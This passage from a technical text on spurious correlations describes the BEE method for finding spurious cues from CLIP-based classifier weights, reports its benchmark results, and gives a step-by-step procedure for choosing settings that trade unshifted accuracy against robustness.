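Most of these criteria assume that someone knows the cue or that the validation set contains examples on which it misleads. BEE, a method that Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, looks for cues in the way training changes a model's weights. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space:

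1. Caption the training images, extract short phrases from the captions and discard any that name or define a class. The remaining phrases are the candidate cues.
2. Put a linear classifier on top of the frozen image vectors, and start each class's weights at the vector for the class name.
3. Train the classifier. The weights for "fire truck" move towards whatever predicts fire trucks in the data, including firefighters.
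4. Score each candidate by its similarity to the trained weights of a class, minus its lowest similarity to any class. Rank the scores and keep those before the curve levels off.

A summary on the bit-ml project page gives a stricter score, which subtracts the highest similarity to any other class. The difference matters for related classes. If "siren" had similarities of 0.50 to fire trucks, 0.45 to ambulances and 0.05 to goldfish, its score for fire trucks would be 0.45 by the paper's formula and 0.05 by the summary's.

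To check the candidates on ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt. Their classifier recognised every peafowl when the bird appeared alone, but when firefighters stood nearby, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% of the pictures as fire trucks. On the same pictures, a separately trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1% when firefighters were present, and a Swin Transformer's fell to 81.5%, so the association seems to come largely from ImageNet.

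They also removed every cue-conflicting example from the training data of three benchmarks. Group DRO can't help in this setting, because no minority groups remain. On Waterbirds, penalising the classifier for associating the concepts BEE flagged with one class more than another raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with random concepts gave 46.6%. BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to 31.3% on CivilComments, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% on CelebA.

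BEE can find only cues that a short phrase can describe and that appear in the captions. A caption would probably not mention a box of nine pixels, let alone its position. BEE also examines a linear classifier that it trains, so it cannot directly rank fine-tuned networks. Its list of cues is more useful for testing those networks, by adding each suspected cue to validation images of other classes and counting how many predictions change.

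### A procedure for choosing settings

When the cue is known, or a search has turned up a plausible one, the following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Prepare one unshifted validation set and one that exposes the cue, with the cue randomised or the groups labelled. Keep separate test data for the end.
2. Decide how much unshifted accuracy to give up, before seeing any results.
3. Vary the learning rate and training length together, for example five rates from 0.001 to 0.1 with 10, 30 and 100 epochs each. If the rate follows a schedule, each length needs its own run, because halfway through a long run the rate is still high. If the best result lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.
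4. Record both accuracies at every checkpoint. As LaBonte and colleagues found, worst-group accuracy can fall as training continues, so the last checkpoint may not be the best.
5. Plot the two accuracies against each other and discard every setting that another one beats.
6. Among the settings within the tolerated loss, take the most robust. Train it again with several new random seeds, and report the mean and the spread on the test data.

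Rerunning the best setting with new seeds removes some of the luck in the selection. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings per algorithm and reran the best with three seeds. Even then, ordinary training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, too large to establish a one- or two-point difference between methods. Every method being compared should go through the same steps with the same number of runs.

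The choice of settings can depend on how much unshifted accuracy one is willing to lose. In the CIFAR-10 case with boxes on 60% of the training images, the highest unshifted accuracy is 75.8%. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is within a tolerance of 2 points and has a randomised-cue accuracy of 73.4%. It is not within a tolerance of 1 point, where the best remaining choice is plain fine-tuning at the medium rate, with a randomised-cue accuracy of 23.6%. The tolerance should therefore reflect how often the cue is likely to mislead the model in use, as in the calculation with p.

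If nobody can estimate that, one substitute is a rule that Tan and colleagues use to balance accuracy between two groups. The rule picks the model closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value seen on each measure. Here the ideal point is 75.8% accuracy on unshifted data and 73.4% with random boxes. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is 1.7 points from it, and plain fine-tuning at the medium rate is 49.8 points away. The rule weights the two accuracies equally, which is itself a judgement about how much robustness is worth.
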